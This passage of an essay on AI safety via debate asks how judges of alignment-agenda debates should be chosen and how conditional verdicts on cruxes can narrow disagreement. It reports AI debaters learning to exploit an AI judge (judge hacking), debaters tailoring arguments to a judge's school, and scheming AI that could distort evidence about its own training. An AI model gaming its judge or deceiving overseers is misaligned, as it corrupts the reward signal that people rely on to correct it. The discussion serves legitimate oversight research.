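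It must also be hard for debaters to guess the judge's school. If judges are evenly split between the schools, a debater that guesses correctly with probability c and tailors its argument to that guess wins with probability 0.3 + 0.5c. Tailoring is then better than not tailoring once c is above 0.6, which is not much better than chance. Judges who can question the debaters may easily reveal enough for a debater to guess that well. For example, a judge who asks what will happen after a sharp left turn has probably revealed their school. Organisers could limit questions or have someone else reword them, but the judges would then understand the arguments less well.

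Irving and colleagues expected that a model that predicts human verdicts would judge most of the training debates. The same problem can then arise less obviously, because the debaters would learn to win that model's verdicts. If most of its training data came from prosaic researchers, it would tend to reproduce their preferences, even if the human panel that checks the final results is evenly split.

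### Letting the opponent expose tailored arguments

The opponent could also point out when an argument relies on the judge's sympathies. Suppose a tailored argument wins 80% of the time before judges from A, but only 30% when the opponent points this out. If the opponent does so in a fraction e of debates, the argument wins with probability 0.8 − 0.5e. Even if every judge comes from A, tailoring no longer helps once e is above 0.4, so the opponent doesn't need to catch every case.

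Opponents should be good at exposing flaws the judge would recognise, such as a misquoted result or a missing experiment. When a mixed panel reads a single transcript, opponents can also expose contradictions. If a debater tells one school of researchers that tests on current models mean little, then cites such tests to the other, the opponent can quote both passages.

The opponent has to notice the flaw and then convince the judge of it. Kenton and colleagues cite work by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, who found that an untrained critic helps only if it is better than the judge at recognising wrong answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that in 14 of the 20 combinations of models, tasks and formats reviewed, at least 70% of the judges' errors came from accepting a wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues saw no benefit from a critic that wasn't trained alongside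 the solver. When they rewarded a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, it learned slowly, perhaps because the judge was hard to persuade or inconsistent.

A right of reply can help when the judge is weak. When Kenton and colleagues prevented their judge from reasoning at length, judge hacking happened faster. Letting the solver answer the critic brought accuracy almost back to its level with the normal judge. Some of the replies were more forceful than informative, so the extra round didn't make the debaters more candid.

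Opponents are least likely to challenge a premise that the judge's whole school accepts. If a judge is 95% sure that honesty training won't carry over to much stronger AI, an opponent that attacks this belief needs very strong evidence to change the verdict. Its best chance of winning may be a different argument that also assumes the belief is true. Because the same judge rewards both debaters, training would teach the opponent not to challenge the premise.

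## Whose judgment to train on

Debaters have little to gain from attacking a premise that every judge accepts, so the choice of judges determines which premises are safe from attack. Training could use the judgment of one trusted researcher, the developer's own safety staff, a panel from one school of thought, a jury drawn from several schools, or informed outsiders who belong to none. It could also use an AI model's predictions of researchers' verdicts, or the view a judge would reach after long reflection. Nobody appears to have compared these options on alignment agendas. The available evidence comes from datasets of researchers' judgments and from debates about other subjects.

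### Who supplies the judgments in existing datasets

LMCA, the dataset of rated arguments, mostly records Emery Cooper's judgment. In the 2025 paper, Cooper and colleagues ranked AI models by how closely their ratings matched hers. She also went back to the critiques where her ratings differed most from those of the strongest AI raters. This check can catch slips, but not mistakes that she and the models both make.

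TASTE reflects the preferences of ten empirical researchers, so a model's score on it doesn't measure whether the model could judge as an agent foundations researcher would.

Dung takes an example from ordinary model training. In a 2022 paper, Bai, Jones and colleagues trained language models to be helpful and harmless. They left both words undefined and let crowdworkers judge which answers qualified, an approach they considered sufficient for exploring "technical alignment". Dung argues that such results depend on whose idea of helpfulness the researchers adopt. For example, users may underrate long, nuanced answers because they take effort to read. Someone who believes this could conclude that training on users' ratings makes models less helpful than the ratings suggest.

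In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out that human judgments are critical at every stage of alignment training, but that researchers have barely examined the cognitive and social properties of these judgments. They list biased judgment and contested values among five bottlenecks in human supervision.

### One researcher, one school or one employer

A single trusted researcher would give the debaters one standard to meet, and organisers could ask that person to explain any odd verdict. But the low agreement among TASTE's researchers suggests that the debaters would mostly learn one person's preferences. Judging is also slow. Cooper and colleagues took about 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short critique. At that pace, Emery Cooper's 946 ratings in the 2025 version of LMCA would take roughly 80 to 240 hours, and training could need many times more verdicts.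 Organisers could check whether this choice has failed by asking a colleague from the same school to judge a sample of the same debates. If the two rarely agree, the reward largely reflects personal taste.

A panel from one school would average out such quirks. Its members know the literature and can follow a technical dispute without a briefing, and the school might be right. But a shared mistake would be hard for them to notice, because they would still agree, feel confident and find nothing missing from the transcripts. Someone from another school might read the same transcripts and see that neither debater had defended the claim on which the agenda depends.

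The developer's safety staff know its systems best, may have access to unreleased models, and can act on a verdict quickly. However, they work for a company that makes money by releasing models, and it may have hired them partly because they believed in its approach. Dung recommends empowering people without strong commercial interests. It would be a warning sign if the staff almost never favoured an agenda that would delay a release, while outside researchers from the same school sometimes did. The comparison has to stay within one school, or an honest difference of outlook could look like a conflict of interest.

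### Outsiders with no school

Dung also wants people outside the field to examine its value judgments, arguing that researchers may otherwise impose their own values on the public. One of his suggestions is a citizens' panel, in which a large, demographically representative group hears from experts and then deliberates. Outsiders don't have the reputation of a school of thought to defend, and lay people became more accurate after debates about COVID-19 and technology.

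But those debates were about simple facts. Outsiders would find it much harder to tell whether a theory of agency is making progress. Carlsmith has a similar worry about crowd workers and string theory. Outsiders would also need a briefing, and most people who know enough to give one belong to a school of thought. If a prosaic researcher explains the field, the panel may start the debate already seeing experiments on current models as the normal kind of evidence. Organisers could check whether the briefing has this effect by showing the same transcripts to two panels with different briefers.

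Dung suggests that citizens' panels examine which value assumptions are appropriate for alignment research, which might include how cautious to be when a mistaken finding of safety could do great harm. He would not treat a panel's verdict as decisive. He thinks public opinion should inform researchers and modestly constrain them, and that researchers may have some special expertise in assessing such values.

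### A model that predicts researchers' verdicts

Training needs a judge that is cheap and always available. Baig and colleagues suggest AI models that predict expert judgments well could replace researchers' feedback in real work. So far, even the best model on TASTE predicts those judgments much worse than other researchers do.

A model can also predict verdicts for poor reasons. When Baig and colleagues gave models examples of past preferences, the models' explanations often relied on shortcuts, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher preferred. In an agenda debate, such a judge might favor whichever debater mentioned that researcher's preferred technique. Swapping the order of two proposals also changed models' predictions by up to 25 percentage points.

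Small open models have a similar weakness when they judge debates. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Llama-3.1-8B was right 83% of the time when the argument for the correct answer came first, and 42% when it came second. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such effect.

A panel of AI judges doesn't necessarily help. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) used an AI jury on 60 debates to try to offset individual models' biases. Only 38.3% of the jury's decisions were unanimous. The paper left the jury's verdicts out of its main findings, partly because no human expert had checked them.

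Organisers can check for order effects before training begins. During training, they would have to keep asking researchers to judge a sample of the debates. If the model agrees with those researchers less often as the debaters' reward rises, the debaters are probably exploiting the model, much as the solver exploited its AI judge when Kenton and colleagues trained the solver without an opponent. Even if the model predicted verdicts perfectly, organisers would still have to decide whose verdicts it should predict.

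### A judge's view after long reflection

Organisers could instead aim for the verdict a judge would reach after taking as much time as they wanted to read the relevant work, hear the best objections and check each step. This seems close to what people want from a judge, since few people would defend a verdict they expected to abandon after more thought.

Nobody can observe such a verdict, so organisers would have to estimate it from shorter periods of reflection. The evidence on the effects of reflection is mixed. Discussion brought LMCA's raters close to agreement, but they were colleagues applying one rubric, and it didn't raise overall agreement among TASTE's researchers. Longer reflection might not produce agreement either. Christiano and Soares have each thought about the other side's arguments for years. If judges from two schools still disagree after long reflection, organisers who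 want "the considered view" must decide whose view they mean.

Long deliberation may be more useful as a check on training than as the source of training verdicts. Organisers could train on quick verdicts, then pay judges to spend several weeks on a small random sample of the debates. If the later verdicts often reversed the quick ones, that would suggest the debaters were learning to win on first impressions. The later verdicts would not necessarily be better, however, because a judge who spends weeks on a debater's arguments also has more time to be misled by them.

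### What a jury adds

A jury seems to avoid the need to pick a single judge. Carro and colleagues tested several kinds of jury on their questions about supersonic aircraft and other technologies. They simulated the human juries using 216 people who had already judged debates in their experiments. They sorted these people into 72 groups of three who had read about the same question, then calculated how each group would have voted.

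With votes weighted by each person's stated confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it (p = 0.028). With a simple majority, it rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. Accuracy rose by 19.4 points under both methods, and weighting added only two correct groups out of 72, both before and after the debate.

Much of the gain is what voting does to any group whose members become more accurate. If three jurors are each right with probability q, independently of one another, their majority is right with probability

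3q² − 2q³.

Individual accuracy rose from 48% to 59% across the study. For groups of three, the formula converts this to a rise from 47% to 63%, close to the results for simple majorities. Voting makes a group less accurate than its members when they are each right less than half the time, so jurors who are each right 40% of the time form majorities that are right 35% of the time. Nobody knows whether jurors judging alignment agendas are right more than half the time.

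The evidence is mixed on whether jurors should talk before they vote. According to the summary by Carro and colleagues, a 2018 experiment by Navajas and colleagues found that one-minute discussions in small groups improved on the combined judgments of separate individuals. But when Carro and colleagues had 127 people discuss a debate for three to ten minutes in groups of two to four, accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71 out of 100. One possible reason for the difference is the type of question. Research on the wisdom of crowds mostly concerns numerical estimates, where one person's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate, but a choice between two answers leaves no room for compromise.

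The AI juries did worse, and none of the methods significantly improved their accuracy. Carro and colleagues built most of these juries from copies of Claude Sonnet 4, and instructed some copies to hold the true general belief about a topic and others to hold the false one. Juries of seven did no better than juries of three. Requiring a jury of three to reach a consensus reduced its accuracy from 49% to 44%, and most of that loss came from juries in which two of the three judges held the true belief.

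In discussions between copies of Claude, judges in the minority often gave way, and those who were right gave way more often than those who were wrong. When Carro and colleagues mixed five different models and also gave them varied demographic personas, the pattern reversed:

| Jury | Minority judges with the true belief who gave up the right answer | Minority judges with the false belief who adopted the right answer |
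|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Claude | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of Claude | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

The reversal is statistically clear only for juries of seven. The debate lowered the accuracy of the mixed juries of seven from 61.3% to 58.3%, and discussion then raised it to 64.3%, only 3 points above where it started. Carro and colleagues can't say whether the models or the personas were responsible, and they call all their jury results preliminary.

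The juries of identical models and the mixed juries both contained both beliefs, but the mixed juries also had judges who reasoned differently, whatever belief they had been given. The result therefore doesn't by itself support drawing jurors from several schools of alignment research. Jurors from two schools could hold opposite views and still have similar training, read the same forums and make similar mistakes. If the AI results carry over at all, they suggest choosing jurors who also differ in other ways, and having them vote before any discussion.

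### How much one seat matters

Suppose a jury of five chooses between an agenda from school A and one from school B, and each juror votes for their own school's agenda 80% of the time, independently of the others. If three jurors come from A and two from B, A's agenda has a 65% chance of winning a majority. Replacing one of the A jurors with a juror from B lowers that chance to 35%.

The fifth juror decides the outcome only when the other four are split evenly. With two jurors from each school, this happens 51% of the time. A juror from A then votes for A's agenda with probability 0.8 and a juror from B with probability 0.2, so changing that one seat moves the result by

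(0.8 − 0.2) × 0.51 = 0.31,

or about 30 percentage points. Here are the figures for every possible jury:

| Jurors from A | Chance that the majority favours A's agenda | Average share of votes for A's agenda |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94% | 80% |
| 4 | 85% | 68% |
| 3 | 65% | 56% |
| 2 | 35% | 44% |
| 1 | 15% | 32% |
| 0 | 6% | 20% |

Who fills one jury seat can matter more than how good the arguments are. Suppose A's debater argues so well that every juror becomes 10 percentage points more likely to vote for A's agenda. A's chance of winning then rises from 65% to 86% with three jurors from A, and from 35% to 57% with two. Those gains of 21 and 22 points are smaller than the gain of about 30 points from having three jurors from A instead of two.

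The example may understate how much one seat matters, because jurors from the same school hear the same debate and are likely to react alike. If members of a school always voted together, the school with three seats would win 80% of the time, and one seat would move the result by 60 points. The AI juries came closer to this extreme. When three copies of Claude voted separately, they were right 95.5% of the time if two of them held the true belief, and 12.1% of the time if only one did. Among the human groups with weighted votes, accuracy after the debate was 86.1% when most members held the true general belief and 44.4% when most held the false one. Debate had narrowed that gap from 53 points to 42.

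A larger jury reduces each juror's influence but makes the majority school more likely to win. If 60% of the jurors come from school A, a jury of 25 favours A's agenda about 77% of the time and a jury of 105 about 94% of the time. The minority wins less often because chance variation matters less in a larger jury.

In training, organisers can reduce the effect by rewarding debaters for their share of the votes rather than for winning the majority. One seat out of five then changes the average share by 12 points, as the last column of the table shows. A decision about funding or about relying on a method may still have to be yes or no.

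### Rules for allotting the seats

Since seats matter this much, a mixed jury needs a rule for dividing them and a reason for the rule.

Organisers could allot seats by **numbers in the field**, as a parliament does. This rule is simple and hard to manipulate for a single debate. But a school may be large because companies hire people to do its kind of work, which isn't evidence that its agenda would solve the problem. The rule could also reinforce a school's majority. In the example, a school with 60% of the seats wins 65% of the time. If funding followed the verdicts and researchers followed the funding, the school would be entitled to more seats without any new evidence. A promising new agenda would start with hardly any seats, because new agendas almost always have few supporters.

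**Track record** is a better criterion in principle because it would favour people who have been right before, but it is hard to find suitable questions to score them on. Organisers could score researchers' forecasts of experiments on next year's models, but this would mainly test knowledge of current methods. It would provide little evidence about a view like Soares's, which makes few predictions that anyone can check in advance. Years of experience are easier to measure, but they don't show that a researcher has been right.

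Confidence is a possible substitute for a track record, and Carro and colleagues used it as one when they weighted votes. But if votes count in proportion to confidence, two jurors who report 90 have as much weight as three who report 60, so in a dispute between schools, one school could gain influence by being surer of itself. The results from AI judges with assigned beliefs give some reason for concern. These judges were 4 to 13 points more confident in answers that fitted the assigned belief than in answers that didn't, and judges with the false belief were less confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones.

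**Equal shares** spare organisers from deciding which school is better or larger, and in the earlier example they remove the debaters' reason to tailor arguments to one side. But someone still has to decide what counts as a school. If school B splits into two schools that vote alike, a jury with one member from each of the three schools favours A's agenda only 30% of the time. Each school would therefore have a reason to present itself as two.

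Equal numbers also produce ties, which happen 42% of the time in the example jury with three jurors from each school. Organisers could instead use five jurors and pick the school of the fifth at random for each debate, which gives A's agenda a 50% chance of winning on average. This works for training, where rewards average out over many debates, but in a single important decision much of the result would depend on the random draw. Arguments still affect the result under this rule. A debater who made every juror 10 percentage points more likely to vote for A would win 71% of debates instead of 50%.

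Finally, organisers could allot seats by **stakes**, giving more to those who would suffer most from a mistake. If an agenda is meant to prevent a catastrophe, nearly everyone would suffer, so the result is again something like a citizens' panel. The rule also can't settle how to divide the remaining seats between schools whose members would all suffer the same catastrophe. Stakes seem more relevant to the number of votes required. If a mistaken "yes" would be much worse than a mistaken "no", organisers could require four votes out of five before anyone relies on a method. With three jurors from A, the chance that A's method passes then falls from 65% to 20%. This threshold makes less sense for deciding what research to fund, because turning down every new agenda also does harm.

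For training, giving each school an equal share and basing rewards on the share of votes seems easiest to defend. This is mainly because every other rule either requires a fact nobody has, such as which school has been right, or treats a school's size as a sign of merit.

### Who gets to choose the judges

Carro and colleagues cite an old saying among trial lawyers that jury selection wins or loses the case. In the example, a laboratory that fills all five seats from A gives A's agenda a 94% chance of winning, and one that fills them from B gives it a 6% chance. A laboratory can skew the result this way unintentionally. If it invites researchers it knows and trusts, they will probably share its approach, and it can then report in good faith that independent experts supported its agenda.

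A laboratory might reply that it is spending its own money and has to answer for the results. Dung gives this some support. He thinks a liberal society should let people pursue alignment research based on their own values, within limits, whether or not the public agrees. But if the laboratory relies on the resulting research to release a system, others bear much of the risk, which makes it harder to justify letting the laboratory alone choose the judges.

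Dung describes two ways of choosing the values that enter research. The political approach requires them to have some basis in the public's values, while the ethical approach requires them to be the values that the best ethical reasoning supports. He favours combining them. In agenda debates, the political approach would mean giving the public a say in who appoints the judges, and the ethical approach would mean choosing judges who reason well, whoever they represent, but neither would give the laboratory a special claim to make the choice.

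Each school could name its own jurors instead, but it would then have a reason to name its most loyal members. If jurors vote with their school 95% of the time, A's agenda has an 87% chance of winning with three of the five seats and a 13% chance with two. Organisers could let each school reject some of the other's nominees, as lawyers do with potential jurors. If that reduced the rate to 60%, the chances would be 54% and 46%, and the division of seats would hardly matter. Finding jurors who sometimes vote against their own school may therefore achieve more than dividing the seats perfectly. But rejections could remove the people who understand an agenda best, since they may also be its firmest supporters.

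Whoever makes the choice can at least publish the jurors' schools of thought, the rule for allocating seats and how each juror voted. Dung asks alignment researchers to be similarly open about their value assumptions, though he notes that openness only exposes unreasonable assumptions and doesn't correct them.

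## Dividing an agenda question into parts that different schools can judge alike

Organisers who can't find a jury that both schools trust could change the question instead. Judges who disagree about whether an agenda deserves support may still agree about what would have to be true for it to deserve support. They could then reach the same conditional verdict, of the form "if premise S holds, agenda X is better".

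### Finding the crux and debating both cases

The debaters start by finding a crux, a claim that would change one side's conclusion if that side changed its mind about it. They then debate the agenda twice, first supposing that the crux is true and then supposing that it is false. After each debate, the judges estimate how likely the agenda is to be useful in that case. They also estimate how likely the crux is to be true, but this estimate doesn't affect the debaters' reward.

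Language models can attempt the first step. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) prompts a model to list four to eight sub-questions that a forecast depends on and consider whether reasonable forecasters would agree on each answer. The model treats the sub-questions they would disagree on as the cruxes and writes two contradictory premises for each. The prompt is meant for forecasting, where somebody eventually learns the answer.

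For an alignment example, let premise S be that methods tested on current models carry over to much more capable ones. Suppose that after the two debates, all judges accept that agenda X is useful with probability 0.6 if S holds and 0.05 if it doesn't. As with the honesty agenda, a judge who gives S the probability s weights the two cases to get an overall probability of

P(X) = 0.6s + 0.05(1 − s).

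A prosaic judge with s = 0.7 gets 0.435, and an agent-foundations judge with s = 0.1 gets 0.105. They are still 33 percentage points apart, but they now disagree only about S.

The judges may have disagreed more before the debates. Suppose the prosaic judge initially thought X had a 0.7 chance of being useful if S held and 0.2 if it didn't, and the other judge thought the chances were 0.4 and 0.02. Their overall probabilities were then 0.55 and about 0.06, a gap of 49 points. The two debates removed 16 of those points, and the judges' disagreement about S accounts for the other 33. Anyone who saw only the judges' votes on X would miss this progress.

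When judges agree about both cases, the gap between their verdicts is the difference in their values of s multiplied by (0.6 − 0.05). A good crux needs both factors to be large. For instance, two judges might disagree strongly about whether future AI will be conscious, but this would hardly affect their verdicts if X were about equally useful either way.

Stating the premise S in the question also gives debaters one less reason to tailor their arguments to a school. When the question includes the premise that methods carry over, a debater can't win over an agent-foundations judge by predicting a sharp left turn. The judges have to decide how well the conclusion follows from the premise, and they may agree on that more easily than on the conclusion itself.

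However, debaters could make agreement too easy by moving the whole dispute into the premise. For example, every judge would accept "if agenda X solves alignment, X is useful", but nobody would learn anything from it. A simple safeguard is to require a premise that people could have a view on without having heard of X.

### Does looking for cruxes narrow a disagreement?

The most relevant evidence comes from a project in which people, not AI debaters, argued about AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023.

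The institute recruited 22 people who disagreed about how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity doesn't recover. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who were worried about AI.

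The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on a forum and met in pairs for video calls, where they summarised each other's views and suggested cruxes. The organisers wanted questions that would usually have an answer by 2030 and whose answers were expected to change forecasts for 2100 the most. They turned 33 of roughly 250 ideas into questions for quick forecasts. Participants estimated how likely each event was, and how likely a catastrophe would be if the event happened.

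The two groups barely converged. The median sceptic's probability of catastrophe went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's went from 25% to 20%. Even this movement may have had little to do with the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited how policymakers and the public had responded to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Rosenberg and colleagues also calculated how much they would expect the answer to each question to narrow the gap. The question expected to narrow it most was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI could replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents, the expected effect of learning the answer was to narrow the gap by 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. In the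 invented example, learning whether S is true would close the gap completely.

The groups were uncertain about different things, and this seems to have been a larger obstacle than misunderstanding. In a survey at the end of the project, each group described the other's best arguments much as that group did, although some participants still felt misunderstood. But concerned participants would learn most from developments in alignment research, whereas sceptics would learn most from new lethal technologies or a demonstration of an AI seeking power, so an answer that mattered to one group would often not change the other's view.

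Part of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100, but the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Their forecasts of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% and 30%. Concerned participants also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, which sceptics doubted were useful for forecasting. The alignment schools have a similar dispute, and no single event by 2030 is likely to resolve it.

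People can also accept the same premise and imagine different things. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of the premise that an AI resists being shut down. Someone who expects dangerous AI may picture a system that defies powerful governments, while a sceptic may picture a harmless case that only technically meets the definition. Judges of alignment agendas could do the same with S. An agent-foundations judge who supposes that methods carry over, but imagines them only just working on slightly stronger systems, may give X much less than 0.6.

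There are reasons to expect somewhat better results from alignment researchers. The organisers chose people with extreme differences, and many sceptics put the risk so close to zero that they had little room to move. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't coherently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising it above 1%. The judges in the example, at 0.1 and 0.7 for S, have more room. The 5% figure also covers only one question at a time. Nobody asked the participants what they would believe if several of the events happened, so the combined effect of the cruxes is unknown.

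But any test of S would also have to use systems that people can build soon. Suppose a team checks whether a method developed on this year's models still works on next year's. Suppose also that both judges give it a 90% chance of working if S holds and a 50% chance if it doesn't. Bayes' rule then gives these probabilities for S:

| Judge | Before the test | If the method works | If the method fails |
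|---|---|---|---|
| Prosaic | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.32 |
| Agent foundations | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Gap | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.30 |

If the method worked, both judges would be more confident in S, but they would be slightly further apart. On average they give the method a 66% chance of working, so the expected gap after the test is 0.52, about an eighth smaller than their disagreement about S before it.

Scholars who have taken part in adversarial collaborations on other subjects report more change in their views. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% said that neither had, and 41% gave more complicated answers. One scholar in the last group said the studies had shown when their collaborator's intuition holds and when their own does. This is much like a conditional verdict, and neither side abandoned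 its theory to reach it. But the collaborators had new experimental results, which debaters usually lack.

### Starting with research that people can check

Carlsmith proposed in 2025 that developers first automate the alignment research they can evaluate with experiments or formal methods such as mathematical proof. He thinks most of this research is comparable to work in biology or physics, where people have a fairly good record of telling good research from bad.

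Developers would then use the automated researchers to improve the evaluation of conceptual research. These AI researchers could run many experiments on debate and other ways of judging work. They could also study the AI systems that produce the work, by examining their internal workings or testing how their training generalises. For example, suppose people can mark physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not 3. They could train an AI on level 1 and test it on level 2, which would give some evidence about its answers at level 3.

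Carlsmith counts even Einstein's theory of relativity as checkable, because physicists could test its predictions. Organisers of an agenda debate could likewise separate the checkable claims from the rest before it starts. If two debaters disagree about whether honesty training reduces lies in a current model, someone can run the experiment, and the judges can focus on claims that no available experiment would settle.

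Carlsmith's ordering isn't neutral between the schools. An agent-foundations judge may doubt that experiments on debate between today's models reveal much about debate between far more capable ones. This is a milder version of the dispute about S, because the first goal is only research at the level of top human experts, and a judge who gives S a probability of 0.1 might think methods are more likely to carry over that far. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build such automated researchers without major conceptual advances they can't test. He assumes that making superintelligence safe will require more conceptual work.

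He also discusses scheming, in which an AI deliberately deceives people in pursuit of power. A scheming AI could distort the evidence about how its training generalises, so he is more hopeful about getting checkable research from such a system than about getting conceptual research. Bowkis and colleagues point out that, even without scheming, developers can't directly measure whether an AI's ability has carried over to a task if they can't evaluate its performance on that task. A better physicist could mark the level 3 answers to the physics problems, but nobody could mark a verdict on agendas.

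### Parts that remain a matter of judgment

Dividing a question works best when people can answer the smaller questions reliably. Bowkis and colleagues argue that in alignment research, some of these smaller questions will still require difficult judgments on which experts disagree. They give the example of judging how relevant an experiment on a particular model organism is to whether the next AI system is scheming. If a judge gets this wrong, every safety assessment that relies on the experiment may be wrong too.

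S is a question of the same kind. The procedure separates S from the rest of the dispute but doesn't make it easier to answer. The debaters could divide S further, for example into whether AI capabilities will rise gradually and whether tests can reveal a motive a model is trying to hide. These questions are more specific, but researchers disagree about them too.

Bowkis and colleagues still think that division is useful if each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often this is true in alignment research. In the example, the two conditional questions are plausibly easier, because neither requires the judges to predict whether methods will carry over. S could easily be as hard to judge as the original question about X, but separating it lets readers see how much of the verdict depends on S.

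### Putting the parts back together

An agenda usually depends on more than one disputed claim. Five yes-or-no claims have 32 possible combinations of answers, and few judges would sit through a debate on each combination. Getting a probability for each claim and multiplying them would be quicker but can give the wrong answer.

Suppose X works only if S holds and developers have time to fix whatever goes wrong, and a judge gives each condition a probability of 0.5. The probability that both hold is 0.25 if they are independent, but it could be as high as 0.5 if both depend on whether capabilities rise gradually. Two judges could therefore agree on the probability of each condition and still differ by a factor of two on the probability that both hold.

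Bowkis and colleagues consider this a weakness of existing oversight methods. In the standard theory of debate, the debaters break a claim into the steps of a deductive argument, so the claim is true if every step is. A safety assessment of an AI instead combines many uncertain findings, whose errors tend to be correlated. The AIs that produced the findings may share training data, the human reviewers may share biases, and the studies may share assumptions.

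They ask readers to imagine ten papers, each with evidence that the next AI isn't scheming, which all assume the same framework for understanding how AI systems behave. Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose a judge starts at even odds and each paper doubles the odds that the AI is safe. If the papers were independent, the odds would rise to 1,024 to 1, leaving a risk of about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the framework is wrong, that the papers are worthless if it is, and that they don't affect the 30%. The risk is then

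0.7 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 50% ≈ 15%.

The judge could underestimate the risk by a factor of about 150 even if none of the ten papers contains a mistake. A series of agenda debates could mislead in the same way. If X won ten debates with arguments that all assumed S, the ten verdicts would be no more reliable than S.

A conditional verdict deals with this well when people know what the shared assumption is, because they can make it the premise, but it doesn't help with an assumption nobody has noticed. Bowkis and colleagues add that a group of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them appear connected. They suggest borrowing methods from safety engineering, where researchers have proposed mapping such connections with Bayesian belief networks (diagrams of which claims depend on which, with probabilities attached). Relying on a few key papers would make the connections simpler, but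 people would then have to trust whoever chose the papers. They would likewise have to trust debaters who choose a few cruxes out of many.

### When the schools share no conditional

In the example, both judges accept a probability of 0.6 that X is useful if S holds. But by "useful" the prosaic judge may mean that X would make AI systems more honest, while a judge who shares Soares's definition of the problem may mean that X would help people aim an AI whose capabilities had far outgrown its training. If so, they have given the same number to different claims. This is a small case of the incommensurability that Kuhn described.

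Organisers can look for signs of this by comparing each judge's answers. Suppose the agent-foundations judge accepts the figures of 0.6 and 0.05 and gives S a probability of 0.1, but still puts X at 0.02 instead of the 0.105 that these figures imply. Something outside the conditional verdict is counting against X. The judge may have made an arithmetic mistake, have a second crux in mind, or believe that X addresses the wrong problem.

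Replacing "useful" with an observable outcome would make the judges' answers comparable, but research on consciousness suggests that the outcome could be peripheral to what each school cares about. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* reports an experiment from an adversarial collaboration between rival theories of consciousness. It notes that theories in a pre-paradigmatic field may try to explain such different things that an experiment tests one of them much more directly than the others. Supporters of the other theories then need extra assumptions to make any prediction, and they have little confidence in the result. If the organisers insist on experiments for which every theory makes a prediction, they may end up testing something peripheral to all of them.

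Researchers from both alignment schools could predict how often next year's models will make false statements, but an agent-foundations researcher might do this quite accurately and still not regard the result as a test of either agenda. Likewise, an agent-foundations agenda may rest on the premise that a mathematical theory of ideal agents would apply to real AI systems, and a prosaic judge may have no idea what would follow if that were true. If the schools can't agree on any informative conditional, the organisers should report that, so readers know that a verdict for either agenda depends partly on how the judge defines alignment.

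### What a funder can do with a conditional verdict

Suppose a funder is choosing between X and a theoretical agenda, Y, and the judges agree that Y has a 0.2 chance of being useful whether or not S holds. The conditional verdict is that X is better if S holds and Y is better if it doesn't. The funder still needs to estimate s, the probability that S holds, but a rough estimate is enough. X is the better choice when 0.05 + 0.55s is greater than 0.2, or when s is above about 0.27. A funder who is sure that S is at least 40% likely can choose X without settling whether the right figure is 40% or 70%.

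Funders can also divide their money. Suppose that each doubling of an agenda's budget adds the same amount to its benefits if the agenda turns out to be useful, and that the benefits of X and Y are equally valuable. The funder then does best, on average, by dividing the budget in proportion to each agenda's probability of being useful. The table includes a funder who averages the two judges' probabilities for S:

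| Who decides | Probability of S | X is useful | Y is useful | Better single choice | Share of budget for X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-foundations judge | 0.1 | 10.5% | 20% | Y | 34% |
| Funder | 0.4 | 27% | 20% | X | 57% |
| Prosaic judge | 0.7 | 43.5% | 20% | X | 69% |

The judges would make opposite choices if they had to pick one agenda, but if they could split the budget, each would give both agendas about a third or more. The exact shares depend on how quickly extra money becomes less useful. If it stayed equally useful, each judge would put the whole budget into one agenda.

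The funder could also pay for research on S. If the funder has to pick one agenda now, the best choice is X, which has a 27% chance of being useful. If the funder could learn whether S is true first, they would pick X when it is and Y when it isn't, and the chance would rise to

0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.36.

The extra 9 percentage points are an upper limit on the benefit, since any affordable test would leave some doubt about S.

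A funder can also use a conditional verdict to see which agendas are likely to fail together. Suppose another agenda, Z, has the same chances as X, 0.6 if S holds and 0.05 if it doesn't, and that once S is settled, one agenda's success doesn't change another's chances. With s at 0.4, Z has a 27% chance of being useful and Y only 20%, so a simple ranking would put X and Z at the top. But the chance that at least one agenda succeeds is 39% for X and Z, and 42% for X and Y. A funder who can afford two agendas and mainly wants one of them to work should choose X and Y, because Y can still succeed if S is false.

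## Testing whether verdicts follow the judge's school

A conditional verdict helps a funder only if judges from both schools would reach it. Organisers can check this before they train debaters on judges' verdicts. Nobody appears to have done so for agenda debates, but people who study scientific peer review have long tested whether referees favour work that fits their own views. Their study designs mostly carry over to alignment, though their numerical results may not.

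### The same methods with opposite results

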